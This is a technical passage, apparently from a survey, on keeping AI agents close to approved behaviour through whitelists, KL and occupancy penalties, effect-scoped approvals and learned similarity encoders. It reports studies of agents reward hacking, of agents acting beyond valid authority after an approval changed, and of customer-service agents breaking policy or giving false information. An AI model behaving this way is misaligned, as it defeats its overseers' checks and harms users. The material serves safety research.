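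Rudner and colleagues studied policies that controlled simulated robots with continuous movements, and each policy gave a bell-shaped distribution of actions. Suppose the new policy has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference policy's by 0.1. If the reference policy's spread is also 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the reference policy's spread shrinks to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 97 nats, although the new policy hasn't changed. A penalty on divergence then pulls the agent strongly towards the reference policy's mean, even when that mean is a poor guess. Rudner and colleagues got better results with a reference policy whose spread grew away from the demonstrations, but they measured learning and task performance rather than safety. A learned imitator can also fail in other ways when an agent optimises against it.

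*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training, which lets the model keep improving. The penalty then no longer keeps the model close to the original reference policy, because small changes can add up across replacements, just as a series of one-character edits can turn one folder's path into another's. If people trusted the original policy, someone has to review each replacement or keep measuring the model's distance from the original.

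### Matching an approval to its effect

The same action can have different effects in different states. For example, if somebody saves an important file under a name already approved for deletion, the approved action would delete that file. An approval therefore has to include more than the text of an action. It should specify which object the action may change, what change it may make, and which facts must still be true when the change happens.

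Failures to do this have affected agents already in use. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security advisories for three agent products, each describing a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover the effect that the product carried out, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained in force after facts it relied on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Because the review included only flaws involving effects outside an approval's scope, it does not show how common such failures are.

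Santos-Grueiro proposes tying each approval to an exact effect and checking it at the moment the change takes place. The service making the change must confirm that the approval is still in force, that the facts behind it still hold, and that the requested target, operation and content are the approved ones. It must also confirm that all this evidence belongs to the same approval. Suppose one approval is still in force but was given for version 7 of a record, while another was given for the current version 8 but has since been withdrawn. A system that checks separately for an approval in force and an approval of the current version will find both, although no valid approval covers the change.

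Relying on the agent to notice such changes works poorly. Santos-Grueiro tested five models by altering an approval or one of its conditions partway through a task. When the agents were not told of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. Telling them reduced these figures to one and zero, but a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, still acted without valid authority in 15 runs. A check built into the service blocked every unauthorised change by design and added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

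With this remedy, a person can still whitelist a class of actions, as long as the system derives a separate approval for each exact effect within the recorded scope. However, the check covers only the facts that designers have listed as relevant, and it can't correct a bad decision, such as an approval of candidate D. Approving each action correctly is also not always enough. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor that checks actions one at a time can't enforce some policies spanning several executions without raising false alarms.

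## Comparing outcomes

Candidates A and C delete the same disposable log with different commands, and people would allow both. A rule can treat them alike if it compares the commands' effects instead of their text. In such a rule, f(*a*) represents what action *a* changes in the world, and d measures how much that change differs from one people have approved.

To apply the rule, the designers have to decide which variables describe an outcome, how long after the action to check them, what baseline to measure the change against, and how to predict that change before the agent acts.

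### Variables, period, baseline and prediction

If the designers of the disk-cleaning agent record only how many files disappear, the rule permits A, B and C because each removes one file, as the approved command does. It permits B even though B destroys an audit record. If the designers also record whether a removed file was the only copy, B no longer matches. Candidate D shortens the retention setting and removes nothing that day. Any usable whitelist has to permit outcomes in which nothing is lost, so D passes unless the designers look more than a week ahead.

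| What the designers record | A (harmless) | B (harmful) | C (harmless) | D (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files removed within a day | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Also whether any was the only copy, within a day | Permit | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
| The same, within two weeks | Permit | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |

Recording changes to settings would catch D immediately, but the rule would also block every harmless settings change until somebody approved it.

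*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, already applies a whitelist of outcomes. It runs each task in an isolated copy of the software and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or updated. Each change must either match one that the task calls for or affect only fields on an ignore list. Any other change fails the whole task, however much of it the agent completed. The check doesn't cover how the agent made the changes, so it would treat A and C alike. It also misses harm that appears only in the ignored fields.

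The designers can compare the disk after the action with the disk before it, or with the disk as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Using the earlier disk as the baseline counts every file that other programs delete in the meantime against the agent. Using inaction as the baseline avoids this, but it can allow real damage. If a faulty scheduled job is going to erase the audit record tonight, an agent that erases it this afternoon makes no difference to tomorrow's disk, so the rule would permit B.

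A rule applied before the agent acts also depends on predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used language models to predict the consequences of proposed actions. In the strictest setting, a gate sent an action back for revision if its predicted consequences looked unsafe. On digital office work, the gate raised the safety scores of all four agents tested, for example from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Terra. On simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, but lowered that share for the other three agents. Runs with the gate used about six times as many tokens as runs without prediction on the office work, and about three times as many on the household tasks.

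Predictions were much less reliable for events further ahead. A predictor could also have high overall accuracy while missing many risky actions, because most actions were safe. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so part of the benefit may have come from making the agent reconsider rather than from foresight. These results suggest that prediction may not reliably catch cases like D. *SafePred* (2026), which describes one such predictive system, notes that long-term harms come from decisions that look harmless at first, while existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

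Designers can sometimes try an action instead of predicting its result. *Planarian* (2026) describes a way of managing an agent's environment so that the agent can explore alternatives separately and undo unwanted changes. Running B on a copy of the server would show the missing record immediately. To test D, designers would have to run the copy's clock forward by a week. No copy of the server can show how a customer will respond to an email.

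### The causes of sensory data

An agent learns about outcomes through cameras, directory listings and reports from other programs, and different outcomes can produce the same readings. This is why Arbital's conservative concept covers burritos themselves rather than photographs of them, since a poisoned burrito can look just like a safe one in a photograph.

The same thing can happen on a server. If the designers describe an outcome by the file names in a directory, an agent could replace the audit record with an empty file of the same name without changing the description. Adding file sizes would expose the empty file, but not one padded to the right length. To compare causes, the system needs a model that infers from all the available evidence whether the record still exists. As Yudkowsky's entry acknowledges, the system in practice compares outcomes using its model of the causes, and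 that model can be wrong.

In an experiment from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), a simulated robot has to water tomatoes, but if it steps into a bucket, every square appears to hold a watered tomato. An ordinary learning agent seeks out the bucket because the illusion brings a high reward. The researchers' method compares what the agent would do after learning from a new experience with what it would do otherwise, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to a lower return by its current estimate. In the tomato world, the method worked only with a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. The researchers supplied that model, so the experiment shows that such a model helps but not how an agent could acquire one.

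An AI with a model of causes still needs a conservative concept. Yudkowsky discusses an early proposal to train an AI on examples of smiling faces. Even if the AI has to produce real objects rather than pictures, a simple concept of a smile may also cover tiny molecular smiley faces, which the AI could make in enormous numbers.

### Turner's whitelist of object changes

*Worrying about the Vase* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2018) proposes a whitelist of changes to objects. The vase comes from a standard example in which a robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot may knock over a vase in its way. Nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't break, so Turner lists the changes it may cause and penalises all others.

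The system divides the world into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. The designers build a list of acceptable changes by showing the system examples. Suppose an action lowers the probability that an object is a vase from 80% to 10%, and the probability of "shards" rises by the same 70 percentage points. If the list doesn't include the change from vase to shards, the agent receives a penalty proportional to that shift. As with a KL penalty, a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for an unlisted change.

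The list records the direction of each change, so it can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one. A simpler measure, such as the total distance that all particles move relative to what would have happened without the agent, penalises breaking a vase as much as saving one that was about to break. Turner quotes the researcher Victoria Krakovna's point that, under such a measure, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase might collect the reward and then break the vase, because this returns the world to its default course.

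An agent can also combine permitted changes to reach a result nobody approved. If the list allows a change from *x* to *y* and another from *y* to *z*, the agent can turn *x* into *z*. For example, an agent with separate permissions to compress audit records into archives and to delete old archives could delete the records in two steps.

Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most 5 by 5 squares. The agents earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly and received no explicit penalty for breaking things on the way. An agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error, broke over 80 vases. With the whitelist added, the agent broke none and still completed every world at reasonable levels of noise in the object recognition. As the noise rose further, it failed to complete up to 10 worlds. The worlds were tiny,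 and the system already had classes that fitted the possible damage, so the result provides little evidence about settings where the designers don't know which classes they need.

Turner pointed out several kinds of harm that the whitelist would miss or even encourage. A robot that passes a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the penalty is zero because the object is still a hard drive. Likewise, an agent could overwrite an audit record with zeros, and the object would still be classed as a "file". Slow changes can also escape the penalty, because it discounts small shifts in belief that might be sensor noise. An agent could also start a harmful process, look away, and later treat the damaged object as a new one.

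The whitelist can also lead an agent to interfere with people, because it penalises unlisted changes no matter who causes them. The agent can reduce its penalty by stopping others from making such changes, perhaps by locking objects away. Turner called this clinginess and considered it a serious unsolved problem, though he later linked to a possible solution with its own drawbacks. One commenter thought the method might help with housecleaning robots but would stop working at some level below superintelligence. Turner also doubted it would work in much more capable systems. He sketched a version that compares learned features instead of named classes.

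### Occupancy measures

A whitelist of object changes judges changes one at a time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare where two policies spend their time over a whole task. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure:

μ_π(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σ γᵗ · 1{*s*ₜ = *s* and *a*ₜ = *a*}],

where the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the policy is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, for example, step 100 counts about 37% as much as step 0. The factor (1 − γ) makes all the occupancies add up to 1.

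A policy's average discounted reward is the sum of μ_π(*s*, *a*)R(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same reward under every reward function R that depends only on the state and action. Designers can then be sure that the policies are equally good without knowing what people value, provided that the state description includes everything people care about.

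One of the researchers' simulations, in which a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, shows why this comparison can differ from a comparison of actions. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy chooses similar actions at each step, but over time its patients' glucose levels can move far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes those levels because they are part of the state.

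### What a small change in occupancy guarantees

Designers usually can't write down the true reward R, so they train the agent on a proxy reward R̃. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r*-correlated if it has a correlation of *r* > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy encounters. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drive roughly as people do. But a policy trained only to raise average speed stops a car on the on-ramp forever, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the stopped one never arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking because the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

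Their Theorem 5.1 limits how bad this can get:

[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/*r*) { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − *r*²) χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref)] }.

- The **left side** is the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy. J is average discounted reward, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy.
- The **first term in the braces** is the gain in proxy reward, scaled in the same way. Designers can measure it.
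- The **chi-squared divergence** χ² is the sum of (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref over all states and actions. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time on some state and action and the new policy spends 10%, that pair alone adds 9.8 to the sum. It would add only about 0.46 to the KL divergence.
- The **factor √(1 − *r*²)** makes the penalty larger when the proxy is less reliable. It is 0 for a perfect proxy and 0.8 for *r* = 0.6.
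- The **factor 1/*r*** seems to favour bad proxies, but the whole bound can't exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − *r*²)) / *r*. That multiplier is about 0.63 for *r* = 0.9 and only 0.27 for *r* = 0.5.

The proof first rescales the true reward to Z and the proxy to Z̃, so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Under that policy, the mismatch Z̃ − *r*Z has mean 0 and variance 1 − *r*². When the policy changes, the mean of the mismatch can rise by at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

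The theorem applies only if every action the new policy takes in a state is one the reference policy sometimes takes in that state. This condition is a strict whitelist of state-action pairs. For pairs outside the whitelist, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount.

To use the theorem, designers train the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − *r*²). If they can raise the bound above zero, they know that the true reward has improved. However, for every *r* between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some permitted policy does better on both rewards but no permitted policy makes the bound positive. Designers also need to know *r*, which depends on the true reward that they couldn't write down.

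### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

Developers more often penalise the divergence between action distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty can't give a comparable guarantee for long tasks. For any penalty weight and any measure in the family that includes KL and χ², there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward.

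In the construction with *r* = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, for example, nothing the agent does matters in three-quarters of runs. Nearly all the other runs start in a good state, which earns +1 of true reward per step but −1 of proxy reward. The agent can move from there to a bad state, where the rewards are reversed, but it can't move back. The reference policy has a 1% chance of making this move at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance.

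The KL divergence between the two policies in the good state is only about 0.004 nats, but in the runs where the choice matters, the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from one-half to two-thirds. Across all runs, the true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations and the proxy reward rises by the same amount. A KL penalty would need a weight of more than 250 to outweigh the proxy's gain. As γ approaches 1 and the two probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the required weight grows without limit, while the loss of true reward stays about the same.

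The occupancy measures, by contrast, differ substantially. Theorem 5.1 guarantees that the loss is at most 0.12 standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter bound from the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In this example, that bound is 0.085, and the actual loss is 0.083.

For single-turn chat, the two kinds of penalty coincide. The state is the user's prompt and the action is the model's whole response, after which the task ends. The occupancy of a prompt and response is therefore the probability of the prompt times the probability that the model gives that response to it. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the first factor cancels when designers compare them, leaving only the difference in responses. The KL versions of the two penalties also coincide if each token counts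 as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens can produce any given text so far.

This stops being true when an agent uses tools, because a website may respond unpredictably and different actions can lead to the same state, as A and C do on the server. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ for language models trained on tool use or long conversations.

### Experiments in five environments

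Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in the traffic and glucose simulations, a pandemic simulation, a chat model and a version of the tomato world. They estimated the occupancy divergence by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for the χ² version of each penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

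| Environment and proxy | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty | State-action occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic: leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose: favours cheap treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes: how watered they appear | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
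| Chat: a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference. In the glucose simulation, the best action penalty prevented the disaster but still left patients slightly worse off than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty greatly improved the reward, bringing it close to the −43.4 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the occupancy penalty had only a small advantage. In the pandemic simulation, it prevented reward hacking but improved the reward by only about 1.1, compared with 9.6 from training on the true reward.

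These figures overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best weights by looking at the true reward, which Liu and colleagues point out designers can't do. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation, raising the weight of the state-action χ² penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 was enough to drop the result to −113.3, well below the reference policy's. A weight of 0.05 would have been large enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply to an exact penalty, so the failure must have come from the training, the estimated divergence, or visits to situations that the reference policy never reached.

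Liu and colleagues found such visits in policies trained by the original method. The discriminator had received too little training, so it underestimated how unusual some states and actions were. More training greatly reduced the visits. The researchers found none in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but warned that the discriminator may have failed to detect rare events.

### When no penalty weight works

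Avoiding harm is easier than learning to do the task well, and a penalty strong enough to prevent harm may also prevent that learning. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with three policies for each of four grid worlds. The frozen policy had learned in a safe version of the world and then stopped learning. The hacking policy had learned from the flawed reward, and the intended policy from the true one. The researchers scored each policy by its observed reward minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the frozen policy, and checked whether any positive λ would give the intended policy the highest score.

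A policy's score is J − λD, where J is its observed reward and D is its divergence from the frozen policy. The subscripts I, F and H refer to the intended, frozen and hacking policies. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if λ < (J_I − J_F) / D_I. If the hacking policy diverges more than the intended one, the intended policy beats the hacking policy only if λ > (J_H − J_I) / (D_H − D_I). For example, if the frozen, intended and hacking policies earn 10, 14 and 30, and the intended and hacking policies have divergences of 2 and 4, λ would have to be both below 2 and above 8 for the intended policy to beat the other two, which is impossible.

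The table shows the percentage of the ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. Because the trained policies always chose the action they rated best, the researchers added randomness in two ways. The "soft" policies gave higher probabilities to actions with higher estimated values, and the "5% random" policies took a random action 5% of the time.

| Policies and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
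|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In 9 of the 16 combinations, no run had a suitable weight. In rocks and diamonds, where flipping a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no suitable weight existed under any version of the test. Even where suitable weights existed, each run might have needed a different one.

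The test is limited because it ranked three finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty. Such training might have found a fourth policy that was safe and better than the frozen one, though not as good as the intended one. The test therefore shows that the penalty often can't select the best behaviour, but not that it is useless in these worlds.

The two sets of results probably differ largely because of their reference policies. In their tomato world, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the reference policy on the true reward and then made it act randomly 10% of the time. Good behaviour was therefore already close to the reference, and the agent mostly had to remove the reference policy's random mistakes. Opryshko and colleagues started from a policy trained in a simpler world, so the intended behaviour could require a larger change. The results suggest that staying close in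 occupancy works well for preserving and refining behaviour that people already trust, but not for reaching good behaviour that is very different from it. Theorem 5.1 is consistent with both findings, since it limits losses but does not guarantee that the agent can improve.

Opryshko and colleagues' own method needs no reference policy and performed about as well as training on the true reward in these four worlds and three robot simulations. But it needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it can fail if the agent's learned reward model already rewards the wrong thing.

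### Acceptable outcomes by unacceptable means

Suppose the agent finds an administrator's password in somebody's email and uses it to delete log 42. The disk ends up exactly as it would after candidate A, so a rule that compares disks permits both.

In tests, customer-service agents also often complete a task but act improperly along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined airline and retail tasks that three language models had completed successfully according to the benchmark τ-bench. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27–78% of these successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. No model completed more than 24% of tasks without violations in all four attempts. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5, one of the three models tested, also judged the violations, and because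 a manual review of 131 cases found faults in the benchmark itself.

Some of these violations are bad outcomes that the benchmark doesn't record. For example, a customer who is told a false refund policy may lose money even if the company's database is correct. Designers can address such cases by adding variables to the benchmark. Other violations, such as skipping a required authorisation, would be wrong even if they had no further effects. *GroundEval* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent gives the right answer but bases it on documents it wasn't allowed to use.

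*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks both whether the final state is right and whether the user authorised every step that changed shared data. If a request could refer to either of two customer records and the agent guesses correctly, the final state is the same as if it had asked, but an agent that keeps guessing will eventually change the wrong record.

The record of an agent's actions and the state it leaves behind can reveal different harms. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave one language model the record of an agent's actions and let another inspect the final state. In two test environments, the first model found 53% of confirmed harms, and the two together found 94%. A single model given both kinds of evidence did no better than the two together, and it missed more harms than the model that saw only the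 final state.

Yudkowsky's conservative planning also checks the steps of a plan. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI finds a loophole in its measure of impact and plans to turn all the matter within reach into pink-painted cars. A rule that limited only measured impact would permit the plan. But the plan includes taking stars apart for materials, which resembles nothing people have approved, so a conservative planner would not take that step automatically. If applied too strictly, the same check would reject C for using an unfamiliar command, so the designers still have to decide which differences in method matter.

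## Comparing learned features

A rule that compares outcomes can use only the variables its designers thought to record. Designers can avoid depending on such a list by training an encoder, usually a neural network, to turn each case into a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and then comparing the vectors. In the acceptance rule, f is the encoder, and the distance d is often the straight-line distance between two vectors or one minus their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

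Training, rather than a person, determines what each number means. It adjusts the encoder until its vectors work well for some task, and it can leave two cases close together if separating them doesn't help with that task. For the disk-cleaning agent, a useful encoder would place candidates A and C, which delete the same disposable log, close to the approved command and place B, which erases an audit record, far away. Whether an encoder does this depends on its training task.

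### Telling matched pairs from unmatched ones

Many encoders learn by contrastive learning, which means telling matched pairs of inputs from unmatched ones. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) describes SimCLR, a widely used version for images. A program takes N images and makes two altered copies of each, for example by cropping or recolouring them. The encoder turns every copy *i* into a vector zᵢ. If *i* and *j* are copies of the same image, training reduces the loss

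ℓ(*i*, *j*) = −s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ + ln Σ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ),

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over every copy *k* except *i* itself, and a small constant τ makes the closest copies count most. The first term falls as the matched copies move together. The second falls as copy *i* moves away from the others. Nobody has to label the images.

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that the method assumes altering an image preserves its meaning. If the program recolours images, the encoder learns to treat colour as unimportant. Engineers who train an encoder on shell commands must likewise choose which changes to treat as preserving meaning. If they make matched copies by changing the build number, A will end up close to the approved command. If they also match commands that have the same effect, C will end up close to it too. But if they swap in random folder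 names so that the encoder can cope with unfamiliar machines, they will teach it to put B next to the approved command, which is a case of excessive invariance.

Even with well-chosen pairs, an encoder may learn to match them from a few easy features and drop the rest, which researchers call feature suppression. For example, if the verb and filename are enough to match the commands in the training data, the encoder may not learn to record the folder.

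### Predicting rewards and next states

Another approach, from reinforcement learning, treats two states as similar if they lead to similar rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is too strict for practical use, because a tiny difference in one probability is enough to separate two states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. For rewards between 0 and 1, with the weights they suggest, it is

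d(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ { (1 − γ) |R(*s*, *a*) − R(*s*′, *a*)| + γ W(P(· | *s*, *a*), P(· | *s*′, *a*)) }.

The first term compares the immediate rewards. In the second, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and W measures how far probability must move between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the distance d between the two states, and W is the smallest possible total. Because W itself depends on d, a program computes d by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99, 459 rounds bring it within 0.01.

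In the server example, suppose each step lasts a day, γ is 0.99 and the agent takes only one action. Each deletion frees enough space at once, while D, the shortened retention setting, frees it only when the records disappear a week later. The table gives the distance between the state after the approved command and the state after each candidate, for two possible rewards.

| Candidate | Reward of 1 for each day the audit record exists | Reward of 1 for each day with enough free space |
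|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 0 | 0 |
| B (harmful) | 1 | 0 |
| C (harmless) | 0 | 0 |
| D (harmful) | 0.93 | 0.07 |

With the first reward, the distance separates the harmful candidates from the harmless ones, and it identifies D as harmful a week before the loss because it accounts for later states. With the second reward, all four candidates are close to the approved command.

Bisimulation distance also limits how much the best achievable return can differ between two states, as *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. With the weights used here, the difference is at most d / (1 − γ). This guarantee covers only the reward in the formula, so although it holds for B in the table's last column, it doesn't help anyone who needs the audit record.

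Calculating the distance for every pair of states is impossible when the states are camera images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead trained an encoder so that the distance between the vectors for two states approximated the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next states. In a driving simulation, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. On simulated robot tasks with unrelated videos playing in the background, it performed much better than encoders trained by contrastive learning or by reconstructing the image.

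This strength is also a danger for a whitelist, because the encoder discards whatever is irrelevant to the reward, and unwanted side effects are mostly things that nobody put into the reward. Training can also fail in ways that matter for safety. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the vectors may grow without limit or collapse together, and that rare rewards cause particular difficulty. If all the vectors collapsed to one point, every case would be at distance zero from an approved example.

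*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds another fault in a common version of the formula, which compares only the average rewards of two states. Suppose an agent earns 0 or 2 with equal probability in one state and always earns 1 in another. The averages are equal, so the formula gives a reward difference of 0, even though only the first state is risky. The paper's revised version averages the absolute differences between individual rewards, which gives 1 here.

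In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language-model agents without needing a reward. They replaced the difference in reward with a language model's verdict on two actions, which is 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. They then added up these values over future steps, with a discount. They used the result to train agents to behave more consistently when starting from the same state, and task progress improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

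An agent can be consistently wrong, so consistency doesn't show that its actions resemble something people approved. The paper's definition would also need changing for a whitelist, because it counts calls to the same tool with different arguments and different outcomes as contradictions. Under that definition, A would be as far as possible from the approved command because it deletes log 42 rather than log 41.

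### Asking people which cases are alike

If designers can't write down a suitable reward, they can ask people which cases are alike and train the encoder on the answers. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for robot movements in *SIRL*, showing a person three movements and asking which two were most similar. People find this easier than giving a score or deciding whether two are similar enough, and they don't have to explain their choice.

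Suppose the person picks P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N. Training then reduces the sum of two terms:

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between the vectors and α is a margin. A term is zero once the chosen pair is closer together than the rejected movement by at least α. For example, if α = 1 and the distances are d(P₁, P₂) = 1, d(P₁, N) = 4 and d(P₂, N) = 1.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. Training will move P₂ closer to P₁, farther from N, or both.

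They first used simulated people in two environments. One was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles, where the simulated person cared about the distance to each object and the angle of the robot's hand. The other was a robot arm at a table, whose movements took 2,037 numbers to describe. There the simulated person cared about four features: the hand's height above the table, whether it stayed upright, and its distances from a laptop and a human. The encoder received only the raw movements and had to compress each into six numbers. Bobu and colleagues compared it with:

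- an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct movements without human input
- encoders trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people, who said which of two movements they liked better
- an encoder trained on the preferences of one person who cared equally about every feature
- an untrained encoder with random weights.

One test measured how well a linear formula could recover the four true features from each encoder's vectors. Another measured how well the vectors helped predict 20 new sets of preferences. With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL did best on both tests in both environments. With only 100 queries on the robot arm, SIRL's predictions were no better than chance. The untrained encoder often beat those trained on preferences, perhaps because preference training had taught them misleading correlations.

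Ten people then each answered 100 similarity queries about the robot arm, in a version where only two features mattered, the distances from the table and the laptop. SIRL's vectors were about twice as good as random ones for recovering these features. They also predicted people's preferences better (p = 0.025), including those of people whose similarity answers were left out of training (p = 0.043). This improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some people struggled to choose when both features changed at once. Bobu and colleagues had told the participants which features mattered, so the study doesn't show that similarity queries would reveal features the researchers hadn't thought of.

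Later work extended the method to video. *What Matters to You?* (2023) found that learning a reward directly from preferences took more feedback than ordinary users could be expected to give, so it used all of the feedback to train the encoder. It asked people to rank videos by preference and treated the rankings as judgements of similarity. A follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), defines agreement between an encoder and a person by whether the videos the encoder places closer together are the ones the person considers more similar.

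*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) compares SIRL with general-purpose models. When the paper's robot can't safely fetch the object a user wants, it offers the most similar object it can fetch. In 15 tests with kitchen objects, SIRL chose the right match 12 times, while GPT-4o and the cosine similarity of text descriptions were each right nine times. When the task was to match a red mug for sorting the kitchen by colour, both general-purpose methods chose a white mug. However, SIRL had the advantage of training on answers from the simulated person who also marked the test. It also received a hand-built list of each object's colour, material and function, so the researchers had already done much of the feature selection.

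People's answers also depend on what they know. When comparing the approved command with B and C, someone who knows that B deletes the only copy of an audit record would pair the approved command with C. But a person who sees only the text might well pair the two `rm` commands, and the encoder would learn that mistake.

### A whitelist of changes between vectors

Designers can use any of these encoders to compare changes as well as actions or states. Turner's whitelist of object changes relied on named classes such as "vase" and "shards", but he also sketched a version without names, which he called latent space whitelisting. The encoder turns an object into a vector, and the whitelist stores each approved change as a pair of vectors, for the object before and after. The dissimilarity of a new change from z₁ to z₂ is

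min over approved changes (start, end) of [d(z₁, start) + d(z₂, end)].

Suppose the encoder describes each storage location on the server with two numbers, the value of its contents and their size, and an empty location is (0, 0). People have approved deleting a log, which changes (1, 5) to (0, 0), and compressing an audit record, which changes (9, 5) to (9, 1). The table gives the scores of some new changes. In A and C, the log is slightly larger than the one in the approved deletion, so it starts at (1, 6).

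| New change | Compared with deleting the log | Compared with compressing the record | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C: delete another log | 1 + 0 = 1 | 8.1 + 9.1 = 17.1 | 1 |
| B: delete the record | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 9.1 = 9.1 | 8 |
| Overwrite the record with zeros | 8 + 5 = 13 | 0 + 9.8 = 9.8 | 9.8 |

With a threshold of 2, the rule permits A and C and refuses the others.

The start and end must come from the same approved change. If a program looked for the nearest start and nearest end separately, it would match B's start with the compressed record and B's end with the deleted log. B's total would be zero, better than A's score, although nobody had approved deleting a record. Each new approval would make this worse, because its start could be paired with every stored end and its end with every stored start.

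The formula should also apply only to objects that change. Otherwise, the rule would forbid leaving the audit record alone, because that would score 4, the distance between the untouched record and the compressed one.

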